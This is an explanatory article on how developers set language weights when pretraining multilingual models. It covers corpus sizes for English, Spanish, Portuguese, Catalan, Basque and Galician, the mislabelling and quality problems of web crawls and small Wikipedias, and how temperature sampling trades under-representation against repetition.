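# Language weights in multilingual pretraining: why lower-resource languages are under-represented and what minimum weights change

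## What decides how much of each language a model reads?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that can continue a piece of text in any of several languages. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from public web pages and Wikipedia. Such a corpus contains far more text in some languages than in others. *UNIMAX* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly 9.7 trillion characters of English in mC4, a web corpus of about a hundred languages. That is more than 92,000 times the amount of Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers.

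Developers can train a model on a different mix of languages from the one in the corpus. For each training sample, the software picks a language, and the probability that it picks Basque, for example, is the language weight of Basque. The weights add up to one, so raising the weight of Basque means lowering the weight of at least one other language. Developers either set the weights by a rule or use an algorithm that learns them, and both methods go wrong most easily for the languages with the least text.

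### Pretraining and its yardstick

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given some preceding words. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network outputs these probabilities at every position in a text. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next word a little more probable in future. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the answers, but this also means the model gets very few corrections in a language with very little text.

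Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words because English dominates the training text. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin show that the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy splits into 27 tokens. A billion tokens of Basque may therefore contain fewer words than a billion tokens of English.

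The score that training tries to lower is the next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Perplexity turns the average loss over a held-out text back into a more readable number:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/n) = e^(average loss), for a text of n tokens

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it chose evenly among ten options. Lower perplexity is better.

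The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* warns that perplexity is very sensitive to how a tokenizer splits text, so it can mislead when used to compare languages as well as models. *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025), a study of language weights from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, reports a perplexity of 5.20 on Basque and 10.80 on English for the same model. The model is surely not twice as good at Basque. More likely, Basque words split into more pieces, and the end of a word is easy to guess from its beginning. Perplexity is safe for little beyond comparing two models on the same language with the same tokenizer.

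### Six languages

Lacunza and colleagues built their corpus from Community OSCAR, a processed collection of crawled web pages, and Wikipedia as of May 2024, then removed exact duplicates. Each collection in one language, such as Basque Wikipedia, counts as one source, so the six languages have twelve sources in total.

| Language | Web text (billion tokens) | Wikipedia (billion tokens) | Total (billion tokens) | Share of corpus |
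|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 327.98 | 4.76 | 332.74 | 61.4% |
| Spanish | 140.61 | 1.19 | 141.80 | 26.2% |
| Portuguese | 62.12 | 0.59 | 62.71 | 11.6% |
| Catalan | 3.48 | 0.45 | 3.93 | 0.7% |
| Basque | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.08% |
| Galician | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.04% |

The last column shows the natural distribution, in which each language's weight is its share of the text in the corpus. English, Spanish and Portuguese together make up more than 99%. In one passage, Lacunza and colleagues give natural shares of 44.65% for English and 0.19% for Galician, but these don't match their token counts. The sources of the text also differ by language, with Wikipedia supplying nearly half of the Galician and under 2% of the English.

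Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan and Galician are closely related Romance languages, descended from Latin. Basque has no known living relative. It has borrowed words from Latin, Spanish and Gascon but adapted them to its own sounds and grammar, according to the *Multilingual Central Repository* (2021), a project that links lexical databases in these six languages.

### What "low-resource" means

Lacunza and colleagues call English and Spanish high-resource, Portuguese and Catalan mid-resource, and Basque and Galician low-resource. The usual reference for such labels is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, from class 0 ("The Left-Behinds") to class 5 ("The Winners"). It used the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a proxy for unlabelled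 text. Class 0 held 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers. Class 5 held seven, including English and Spanish.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of its class. Joshi and colleagues open with two unnamed official languages. One had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other had about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

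The classes count datasets and give little idea of how much running text exists, which limits their use for pretraining. The *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, merged the six classes into low (classes 0 to 2), mid (class 3) and high (classes 4 and 5). The language table in the companion *Aya Model* (2024) therefore lists Basque and Catalan as "High" and Galician as "Mid". Basque is high-resource in this project and low-resource in another, and both labels are defensible, because it has an active research community that builds datasets but only 0.45 billion tokens in a corpus of 542 billion.

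Later researchers have tried to repair the scheme, in different directions. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, started from speaker population and vitality, meaning how secure a language is in daily and official use. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, argue that Joshi's classes predate the era of large language models, and they redraw the lines by counting words in FineWeb2, a cleaned web corpus with more than a thousand languages:

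- up to 5 million words: extreme-low-resource
- 5 million to 2 billion: low-resource
- 2 billion to 100 billion: mid-resource
- above 100 billion: high-resource

They also find that languages with more speakers don't always have more text. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong web presence, while Saraiki and Kituba have millions of speakers and very little text online.

The most recent revision, *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), replaces the classes with a score from 0 to 100. It scores 8,168 languages on corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel (translated) text, and nearly three-quarters score below 10. The ranking mostly agrees with Joshi's. When two languages belong to different classes, the one in the higher class scores higher 96.2% of the time. But scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60, so the class label hides large differences. Basque again scores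 high for its population, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to institutional and community effort. The index records whether a corpus includes a language but not how much text the corpus has in that language, so developers cannot use it to choose a weight.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "low-resource". Massoud and Ahmadi found that this or a similar label had been applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers closely and found definitions based on politics and money, speakers and experts, data and tools, and a community's say in what researchers build. Data was the most common criterion, and it is the one that matters for language weights. By that criterion, a low-resource language has little digital text available for training,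 however many speakers it has.

### What one language gains from another

Training a model on one language can improve its performance in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer, so a language's small share of the training text does not alone determine how well the model handles it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on labelled examples in one language and test it in another. Transfer works best between languages with similar structure. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) cites tests on finding names in African-language text, where the choice of training language changed the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs to 100, by as much as 14 points.

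Pretraining on a mixture is a different situation, and *ATLAS* (2025) measures transfer there most broadly, with 774 multilingual training experiments and a benefit score for every pairing of 38 languages. Transfer can also be negative, because languages compete for a network's limited capacity. The largest language in a corpus is not necessarily the most helpful. Chung and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 languages in which English was one of only four whose presence in pretraining made the others worse overall.

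This changes how to read the six-language table. Galician has a share of 0.04%, but the training data also includes more than 200 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese, and much of what a model learns from those should carry over to Galician. Basque has twice as much text as Galician but no related languages, so it may well be worse off.

### Share, weight and repetition

Discussions of multilingual training often treat a language's share of the corpus, its weight and the repetition of its text as one thing. The share describes a collection of text, and it stays the same whatever the developer does in training. The weight is the developer's choice. Repetition, the number of times training passes over the same text, follows from both together with the length of the run:

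passes = (language weight × tokens in the run) ÷ tokens available in that language

Take a run of 100 billion tokens on the six-language corpus. Under the natural distribution the weight equals the share, and the formula gives the same answer for every language, 0.18 passes. Training uses a little under a fifth of each language's text, once. For English that comes to 61 billion tokens. For Galician it comes to about 40 million, perhaps a few hundred novels' worth. If the developer feeds in the samples in batches of 128, as Lacunza and colleagues did with their smallest models, a Galician sample turns up in about one batch in twenty. (A minimum weight, a floor under the weight of each source, is one remedy for scarcity of this kind.)

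Now suppose the developer gives all six languages the same weight, one sixth, or 16.7 billion tokens each.

| Language | Tokens drawn, natural weights (billion) | Tokens drawn, equal weights (billion) | Passes over the text, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.4 | 16.7 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 26.2 | 16.7 | 0.12 |
| Portuguese | 11.6 | 16.7 | 0.27 |
| Catalan | 0.73 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Basque | 0.08 | 16.7 | 37 |
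| Galician | 0.04 | 16.7 | 79 |

The Galician weight has gone up more than four-hundredfold, but the corpus contains no more Galician text than before. A longer run at the same weights repeats that text more times. Lacunza and colleagues trained some of their models for about 150,000 steps of roughly 4 million tokens, or some 600 billion tokens in all. That run covered at most 30% of the English text and repeated the Galician text up to 450 times.

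The developer can therefore either leave Galician at its natural weight, which in effect leaves it out, or raise the weight and train on the same pages repeatedly. Chung and colleagues found problems with both options for Yoruba. At a low weight, its loss stayed far above that of English, and a bigger model did little to close the gap. At a high weight, the model began to overfit, meaning it fit the repeated text at the expense of text it had not trained on. In runs of the same length, the largest of their three models clearly overfit while the smallest showed no obvious sign of it, so a weight that looks harmless in a small trial can harm a full-size model. They add that repetition makes a model more likely to memorise private material and uses up training steps that could have gone to new text.

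Cutting every language down to the size of the smallest avoids the repetition but leaves too little data to train a large model. Lacunza and colleagues, who wanted to build a model with 7 billion parameters, calculated that six languages at Galician's 213 million tokens each would give about 1.28 billion tokens, or 3.84 billion over three passes. By the rule of thumb they use, 30 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 128 million parameters.

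More text would ease the problem, and developers can sometimes find it by switching to a different collection. For a later stage of their work, Lacunza and colleagues replaced OSCAR with FineWeb2 (and, for English, with the related but more strictly filtered FineWeb-Edu), which increased the Galician web text from 0.11 to 1.50 billion tokens. With equal weights, a 100-billion-token run would then make about 10 passes over the Galician text instead of 79.

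## Why do web crawls and Wikipedia hold so little usable text in most languages?

When Lacunza and colleagues switched from OSCAR to FineWeb2, their Galician web text grew almost fourteenfold. Both corpora come from the same public crawls, so the amount of Galician in a corpus depends heavily on which crawls the builders process and what they throw away. These choices matter most for small languages, because a careless filter that removes only a little English text can remove most of the Welsh or fill the Welsh data with text that isn't Welsh.

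### From the web to a crawl

Most of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that publishes regular snapshots of the web. Its crawl begins at the home pages of the 60 million highest-ranked sites and follows links for up to six steps, so it can easily miss pages that few sites link to. To make up for this, the foundation adds two or three million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. In December 2024 it also launched the Web Languages Project, which invites speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses.

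Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, ahead of Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. Its method accounts for sites that exist in several languages, which OBDILCI thinks earlier methods neglected, inflating English's share. In *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a language classifier labelled about 40% of the documents in almost a hundred Common Crawl snapshots as English.

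Most languages have a tiny share of web crawls. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* finds 122 languages in the August 2026 crawl that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages. The speaker total in the title is rough, since the table behind it has speaker estimates for only seven of these languages. The count assigns each page to a single language, so a page half in Basque and half in Spanish counts toward only one.

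### Guessing the language

Crawled pages have no reliable language labels, so corpus builders strip out the menus and code and run the remaining text through a language classifier, a small program that relies mostly on short sequences of letters. More accurate neural classifiers exist but are too slow for billions of pages.

A language classifier can only assign labels from its own list. CLD3, the classifier used for mC4, covers 107 languages, while GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, covers 1,880. Text in a language missing from the list is either discarded or labeled as another language. A longer list also has drawbacks. Compared with an older classifier that covers 176 languages, GlotLID led to better models for the larger languages but slightly worse ones for the smaller languages.

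The more serious difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a language makes up a fraction x of the crawl. The classifier finds a fraction of its documents (the recall) and wrongly gives its label to a fraction of everything else (the false positive rate, fpr). The share of documents under that label that really are in the language, the precision, is then

precision = (x × recall) / (x × recall + (1 − x) × fpr)

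A good language classifier might have 95% recall and a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Its precision would be 99% for a language that makes up a tenth of the crawl, but about 9% for a language with one document in ten thousand, because the documents wrongly assigned to that language would outnumber its real ones by about ten to one. The same classifier can score very well on a test set with equal amounts of each language.

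For each of three small languages, Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check 2,000 documents labeled as that language, and the results were about as bad as the formula suggests. Only 2.1% of the documents labeled Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were in Gilaki. The share was 1.75% for Moroccan Arabic and 69% for Bavarian.

To remove documents in the wrong language, Penedo and colleagues listed words for which at least 85% of all occurrences across languages fall in a single language. They then dropped documents that contained none of the target language's listed words, unless the web address pointed to the right language or region. Precision, the share of kept documents that are really in the target language, rose to 95% for Bavarian and 27% for Gilaki, and the filter kept more than 95% of the genuine documents in both. Precision reached only 4% for Moroccan Arabic, which they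 attribute to poor training data for the classifier. About a third of the 1,900 languages tested had more than 10% contamination, as measured by the word lists.

Documents are most often labelled with the wrong language when a small language has a large relative. For *HPLT 3.0*, a corpus from a European research consortium, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had native or fluent speakers inspect samples in 23 languages, with an average of 348 documents per language. At 95% confidence, the share of documents in the wrong language was at most 3% for Galician and 2% for Catalan, but 19 to 31% for Asturian, a close relative of Spanish, and 66 to 75% for Bosnian. The mislabelled Asturian documents were often Spanish, and the Bosnian ones were mostly Serbian. Standard Bosnian and Serbian are so close that the Bosnian figure partly reflects a dispute about names, but a developer who weights the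 two languages separately still gets the wrong amount of each.

### The confidence cutoff

A classifier returns a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Corpus builders discard documents that score below a cutoff. For years they used the same cutoff for every language, 0.5 in CC-100 and 0.7 in mC4.

*Quality at a Glance*, a 2022 audit of public multilingual corpora by Kreutzer and colleagues, found mislabelled and unusable text in many of them and pushed corpus builders to start reading their own data. Chung and colleagues report a severe case from mC4, where only 40% of the documents in the Marathi collection were well-formed Marathi, 50% were in other languages, and 10% were not language at all.

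To remove mislabelled documents, Chung and colleagues raised the language-identification cutoff from 0.7 to 0.95. This removed 6.1% of documents and 5.1% of characters across the whole corpus, but 86% of the Welsh documents, 85% of the Sindhi and 84% of the Luxembourgish. They read several hundred examples and saw clearly fewer mislabelled documents, which suggests that much of the discarded text was probably junk. It is harder to know how much real Welsh was also removed, because a correctly labelled document can score low if it is short, full of names or in a language that resembles another.

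More recent practice is to set the cutoff separately for each language. To choose it, Penedo and colleagues trained small single-language models (1.46 billion parameters) on text filtered at different cutoffs. They averaged each model's benchmark scores, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0.

| Language | Score with no cutoff | Best cutoff they tried | Data removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
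| Arabic | 14.9% | 0.90 | 5% | 16.1% |
| Russian | 12.0% | 0.92 | 5% | 12.7% |
| Turkish | 10.9% | 0.87 | 10% | 11.5% |
| Hindi | 9.7% | 0.48 to 0.56 | 5 to 10% | 9.8% |
| Swahili | 8.8% | 0.54 | 70% | 11.6% |

A cutoff of 0.7 removed 3% of the Arabic data but would have removed more than 70% of the Swahili data. A strict cutoff helped in Swahili because so much of the text labeled Swahili was something else. It hurt in Hindi, where a cutoff of 0.86 removed half the data and the score fell to 8.7%. The score differences are small, though, and the Thai and Telugu scores show no clear trend, so the "best" cutoffs are approximate.

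Penedo and colleagues condensed these results into a formula that works for any language:

cutoff = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

If the documents under a label have a median score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the cutoff is 0.85. If the median is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.25, the formula gives 0.15, and the lower limit raises this to 0.3. A language that the classifier often confuses with similar languages therefore keeps more of its text than it would under a single strict cutoff. The formula gave a cutoff in or near the best range for most of the nine test languages. It also set the cutoffs for hundreds of smaller languages, but those were not tested because the languages lack both the text to train a model and the benchmarks to score it. Those languages also have the worst precision, which a lenient cutoff cannot improve.

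(The 0.3 in this formula is a limit on a document's score and has nothing to do with the minimum weight of a source.)

### Quality filters

Text that passes language identification still includes lists of search keywords, broken pages and machine-made filler. Dataset builders remove most of this junk with simple rules. In FineWeb2, a document must have between 50 and 100,000 words and contain at least two stopwords, common words such as "the" that appear in nearly all real prose. Other rules cover average word length, repeated phrases and lines that end without punctuation.

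Many of these filtering rules use thresholds chosen for English, which don't suit other languages. German words are longer than English words, for example, and Chinese words have fewer characters. Penedo and colleagues therefore computed new thresholds for each language, after training 207 models to compare ways of setting them. Two of their three groups of filters take the thresholds from the language's own Wikipedia, if it has one. Averaged over the nine test languages, the three groups each removed between about a quarter and nearly half of the data.

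Dagbani has about a million speakers and little presence online, but after language identification, Penedo and colleagues' pipeline held 2 terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, more than the 1.32 terabytes of Spanish in the finished corpus. Most of it was English and German. The stopword filter should have caught the error, but it removed almost nothing because its list of Dagbani stopwords was full of English words. These came from Wikipedia, where editors of small editions often copy English articles to translate later, and some standard pages stay in English. After the researchers cleaned the Wikipedias and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani. Builders often train language classifiers on Wikipedia too, so the same English articles may explain why the classifier mislabeled the text.

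Even filters that work as intended remove a larger share of documents from small languages. Kudugunta's doctoral dissertation, *Fixing the Foundation* (2026), describes how Google built MADLAD-400, a web corpus that many multilingual projects use. The builders dropped documents with fewer than five sentences and those in which more than a fifth of the sentences looked suspect. This cut the number of documents by about half overall, from 7.8 billion to 4.0 billion, but by 94% for the median language, from 27,000 to 1,700.

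The builders also read samples from all 498 languages in the first version. They found broken characters in many South and Southeast Asian scripts, which they could repair, and five collections that were in the wrong language. They left out 79 languages, partly to avoid overstating how many the corpus covers. But they read only 20 documents per language, mostly in languages they did not speak, and Kudugunta acknowledges that such an audit cannot detect machine-generated or disfluent text. Even fluent readers don't always agree. In the HPLT check, one Czech annotator marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and another marked 1%.

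The newest filters use trained models to choose the most informative documents, but they are mostly unavailable for small languages. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, matched a baseline model's score on a broad knowledge test with as little as 15% of the training tokens. They released filtered text for only 20 languages, because the number of documents drops quickly beyond those and strict selection would leave too little to train on. Of the six languages in the running example, the release covers Spanish and Portuguese but not Catalan, Basque or Galician. English has similar filtered corpora of its own.

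Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid fixed thresholds in *DCAD-2000*. They compute eight numbers for every document, including length, repetitiveness and language score, and discard documents whose numbers are far from the rest. One of the eight is perplexity under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia in the same language. Where no such model exists, every document gets a perplexity of 500, so perplexity can't distinguish between documents in the languages with the least text.

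### Duplicates and Bibles

The web contains many copies of the same page, and crawlers revisit pages year after year. Most dataset builders remove near-duplicates by using MinHash to find documents that share many word sequences, then keeping one from each group.

Web crawls in small languages contain many duplicates. HPLT 2.0 removed duplicates only within each crawl or collection, while HPLT 3.0 compared documents across all of them for most languages. The average share of unique text segments rose from 52% to 73%, with the largest gains in small and medium-sized languages. The number of languages that took at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven. Much of the text that had seemed to come from the wider web was probably the same Wikipedia articles, collected repeatedly.

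The usable text that remains covers few subjects. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb2's collections, more than half the documents come from websites related to Wikipedia or the Bible, mostly the Bible. They explain that many languages have little else online, and that Bible translations are often the only clean text for training a language classifier. A classifier trained only on scripture in a language may well fail to recognize a football report in that language.

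### What the current corpora contain

These corpora now cover far more than the roughly 100 languages in mC4. The table also includes *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes HPLT 2.0.

| Corpus | Languages | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400 | 419 | 2.8 trillion tokens | Kudugunta |
| HPLT 2.0 | 193 | 8 trillion tokens | *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* |
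| FineWeb2 | 1,868 (not English) | 20 terabytes, 5 billion documents | Penedo and colleagues |
| HPLT 3.0 | almost 200 | 30 trillion tokens | Oepen and colleagues |
| DCAD-2000 | 2,282 | 46.7 terabytes, 8.6 billion documents | Shen and colleagues |

Most of the languages in FineWeb2 and DCAD-2000 have little text. Only 203 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs have 10,000 documents or more, and 2,003 of the 2,282 languages in DCAD-2000 have fewer than 100,000 documents.

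A larger corpus does not always train a better model. Oepen and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on text from MADLAD-400, FineWeb, HPLT 2.0 and HPLT 3.0, each for 100 billion tokens. MADLAD-400 is the oldest and smallest of the four, yet its models scored highest, which the team could not explain. The comparison covers seven languages. The team dropped Basque and Galician because scores on their benchmarks did not improve steadily with training, so there is no good test yet of which corpus has the best Basque text.

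### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is an attractive alternative to web crawls because it covers hundreds of languages, its licence allows reuse, and volunteers check what others write. Corpus builders treat it as a model of good text and use it to train classifiers, set thresholds and compile stopword lists. This works well for English and other large editions, but many smaller editions are much worse, and their faults spread into web corpora, as the Dagbani case shows.

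Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, cleaned the non-English editions much as dataset builders clean web text. They first removed characters from foreign scripts, about 3.4% of the total. The figure was 6% in the Assamese edition, because many of its articles are almost entirely in English. This method cannot detect English articles in editions that also use the Latin alphabet, so the real amount of foreign text is higher. They then removed exact duplicates, about 1% of articles, and near-duplicates, a further 28%. The near-duplicates held only 8% of the characters, so most were very short. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the Yorùbá word for "reference".

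Bots wrote many of the near-duplicate articles on Wikipedia. Earlier estimates put the share of bot articles at 99% in Cebuano and 90% in Waray, both Philippine languages, and 68% in Swedish. Editions with more bot articles tend to lose more articles to the near-duplicate filter (a correlation of 0.63), so an edition's article count is a bad measure of how much usable text it has.

Text written by people can also be flawed. Tatariya and colleagues cite studies in which the Yorùbá and Twi Wikipedias appeared to be written by non-native writers who left out necessary accent marks. In other studies they cite, speakers of Creole languages often could not understand sentences from their own Wikipedias. Filters for length and repetition do not catch these problems.

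A Wikipedia edition's size is not a reliable guide to its quality. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much of their text survived cleaning. More than a hundred languages from Joshi's two lowest classes were in the best tier, probably thanks to dedicated editors. Basque was in the third tier, along with Swedish and Vietnamese. In the running example, Wikipedia supplies more than a quarter of the Basque tokens. Lacunza and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so the near-duplicates in Basque Wikipedia presumably stayed in their corpus and in its token count.

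Small models learned about as well from Wikipedia editions after the bad articles were removed. Tatariya and colleagues trained models from scratch on 50 editions, before and after cleaning, and on a random selection of articles as a control. On finding names in text, the models scored 0.81 with the full edition, 0.81 with the cleaned one and 0.77 with the random selection. On sorting news by topic, the scores were 0.80, 0.82 and 0.76. The Yorùbá model improved on the news task even though cleaning removed about 65% of its edition.

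The gains were larger when an existing multilingual model was trained further on a single edition, then tested on reading comprehension without further training in that language. The cleaned text raised scores by 5% on average. The benefits were smaller in a model trained on the hundred largest editions together, and its scores on one test of logical inference mostly fell. Stricter filters did no better than the basic cleaning and sometimes did much worse. Cleaning a poor edition therefore rarely hurts and sometimes helps, but it also shows how little text the edition contained.

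### How much Galician is there?

Every step from crawl to corpus changes how much text a corpus appears to have in a language. Oepen and colleagues counted all four corpora with the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 3 model, so the counts are comparable. The figures are in billions of tokens, and the last column is the English count divided by the Galician count.

| Corpus | English | Spanish | Catalan | Basque | Galician | English ÷ Galician |
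|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400 | 1,700 | 254 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 | about 1,300 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3,900 | 471 | 18 | 2.0 | 2.7 | about 1,400 |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 17,000 | 329 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.8 | about 9,400 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 16,000 | 658 | 22 | 3.2 | 3.1 | about 5,200 |

Under the natural distribution, a developer would draw English 1,300 times as often as Galician with one corpus and 9,400 times as often with another. Some of the gap arises because FineWeb and HPLT 3.0 remove duplicates less thoroughly from English than from Galician. FineWeb removes English duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can count many times, but it removes duplicates in other languages across all snapshots. HPLT 3.0 makes the same exception for English, Russian and Chinese because comparing all snapshots would take too much computing.

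The order of the two smallest languages also varies between corpora. Lacunza and colleagues had twice as much Basque as Galician, but FineWeb2 has more Galician than Basque, 1.2 times as much in tokens and 1.7 times as much in words. The gap is smaller in tokens because Basque words are long and split into more tokens. The choice of unit can also change the measured size of a whole corpus. HPLT 2.0 has 8 trillion tokens according to its makers and about 11 trillion according to Oepen and colleagues, probably because they used different tokenizers.

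All of these counts include text under the wrong label. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents and 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic, more than its 712 million words of Basque. If the native speakers' check holds for the whole collection, fewer than 100,000 of those documents are in Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 also lists 506 million words of Middle High German, nearly as many as it lists for Swahili. Middle High German has not been spoken since about 1500, so most of that text is probably mislabelled.

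The rules for setting language weights in the next section start from counts like these. An inflated count raises a small language's natural weight, even though little real text in that language may appear in training. Mislabeled text also causes problems when the developer sets the weight by hand. If Marathi had been given a weight of 1% using the old mC4, only about 0.4% of the training samples would have been Marathi, and a higher weight would have added more mislabeled text along with the real Marathi.

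## How do developers turn corpus sizes into language weights by rule?

A weighting rule is a formula that calculates language weights from the amount of text in each language before training starts. A spreadsheet is enough to calculate the weights for a hundred languages, whereas an algorithm that learns the weights has to train at least one extra model first.

Developers face the same difficulty whichever rule they pick. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) called the choice of weights a zero-sum game in *mT5*, their paper on Google's multilingual model of that name. Sampling a small language too much risks overfitting, and sampling a large one too little leads to underfitting, meaning that the model learns less than it could from the text.

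### Natural and uniform weights

The simplest rule is the natural distribution, which in effect leaves the decision to the web crawler and the filters.

Uniform weighting is the opposite extreme. It gives each of L languages a weight of 1/L, whatever the size of its corpus. Lacunza and colleagues use it as their baseline because they consider it the best default for a developer who knows nothing about how the languages are related. They weight each source equally, which in their corpus also weights each language equally because every language has two sources. In a corpus where the number of sources varied, a language with only Wikipedia would get half the weight of one with Wikipedia and web text.

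Developers can also set one language's weight by hand and split the rest equally among the others. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how translation ability develops during pretraining, trained a model on nine languages with a weight of 50% for English and 6.25% for each of the others. Over a run of about 37 billion tokens, languages such as French and Japanese got about 2.3 billion tokens each. All nine languages have plenty of web text, so equal shares do no harm. Equal shares are much worse for Galician, because a 100-billion-token run would repeat its text 79 times.

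### Temperature sampling

The usual compromise between the two extremes is temperature sampling, which raises each language's size to a power below one and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

weight of language l = n_l^(1/τ) / (sum of n^(1/τ) over all languages)

Here n_l is the amount of text in language l, and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the formula returns the natural distribution. As τ grows, the weights approach uniform. (Below 1 the imbalance gets worse, and near zero the largest language takes everything.)

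The ratio between two languages' weights is the ratio between their corpus sizes, raised to the power 1/τ. In the six-language corpus, English has about 1,600 times as much text as Galician, but at τ = 3.33, training draws on English only about nine times as often.

| Language | τ = 1 (natural) | τ = 1.43 | τ = 2 | τ = 3.33 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.4% | 52.0% | 44.3% | 34.6% | 16.7% |
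| Spanish | 26.2% | 28.6% | 28.9% | 26.8% | 16.7% |
| Portuguese | 11.6% | 16.2% | 19.2% | 21.0% | 16.7% |
| Catalan | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Basque | 0.08% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Galician | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| Passes over the Galician text, 100-billion-token run | 0.18 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 18 | 79 |

Up to τ = 3.33, nearly all of the share that other languages gain comes from English, while Spanish stays within three percentage points of its natural share. The ranking of the languages by share never changes. For any τ above 1, the smaller a language's corpus is, the more often training repeats it, and the formula sets no limit on the number of repeats. At τ = 3.33, training goes through the Galician text 18 times and covers about a tenth of the English text.

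Chung and colleagues point out that there may be no value of τ that balances the large languages without repeating the small ones too often. The mC4 web corpus has 70 times as much English as Chinese. With a τ of 3.33, training still uses 3.4 times as much English as Chinese, yet a trillion-token run already repeats the data in the smallest languages more than 100 times.

### Where the usual temperatures came from

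Many papers write the exponent as α, which equals 1/τ, so a high α means a low temperature. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019), which introduced the model XLM, gives the formula with α = 0.5. Four early models made the method standard:

| Model | Languages | Training text | α | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 104 | Wikipedia | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| XLM | 100 | Wikipedia | 0.5 | 2.00 |
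| XLM-R | 100 | Common Crawl | 0.3 (as published) | 3.33 |
| mT5 | 101 | Common Crawl (mC4) | 0.3 | 3.33 |

The α of 0.3 that Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues reported for XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) is probably wrong. Researchers who later retrained the model, with advice from one of its developers, used 0.7, and *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) notes that the original team had actually used this value. Chung and colleagues list XLM-R at 3.33, which is the reported figure expressed as 1/α. Xue and colleagues cite XLM-R as a precedent for 0.3, the best-known setting, which therefore had less of a track record than it seemed.

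Two experiments gave some support for setting α to 0.3. Conneau and colleagues varied α in a 100-language model trained on Wikipedia. Higher values improved results in English and French, lower values improved results in Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 was best overall. Xue and colleagues then tried 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in a 1.2-billion-parameter mT5. They fine-tuned each version on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it in other languages. Average accuracy was 81.1% at 0.3 and 80.7% at both 0.2 and 0.7.

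The averages are nearly identical, but scores for individual languages change much more, so a developer who picks α by the average is mostly deciding which languages to favour. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 improved Russian from 81.5% to 82.8% but reduced Swahili from 75.4% to 70.6%. Lowering α to 0.2 helped Urdu slightly, from 73.5% to 73.9%, and hurt nearly every other language.

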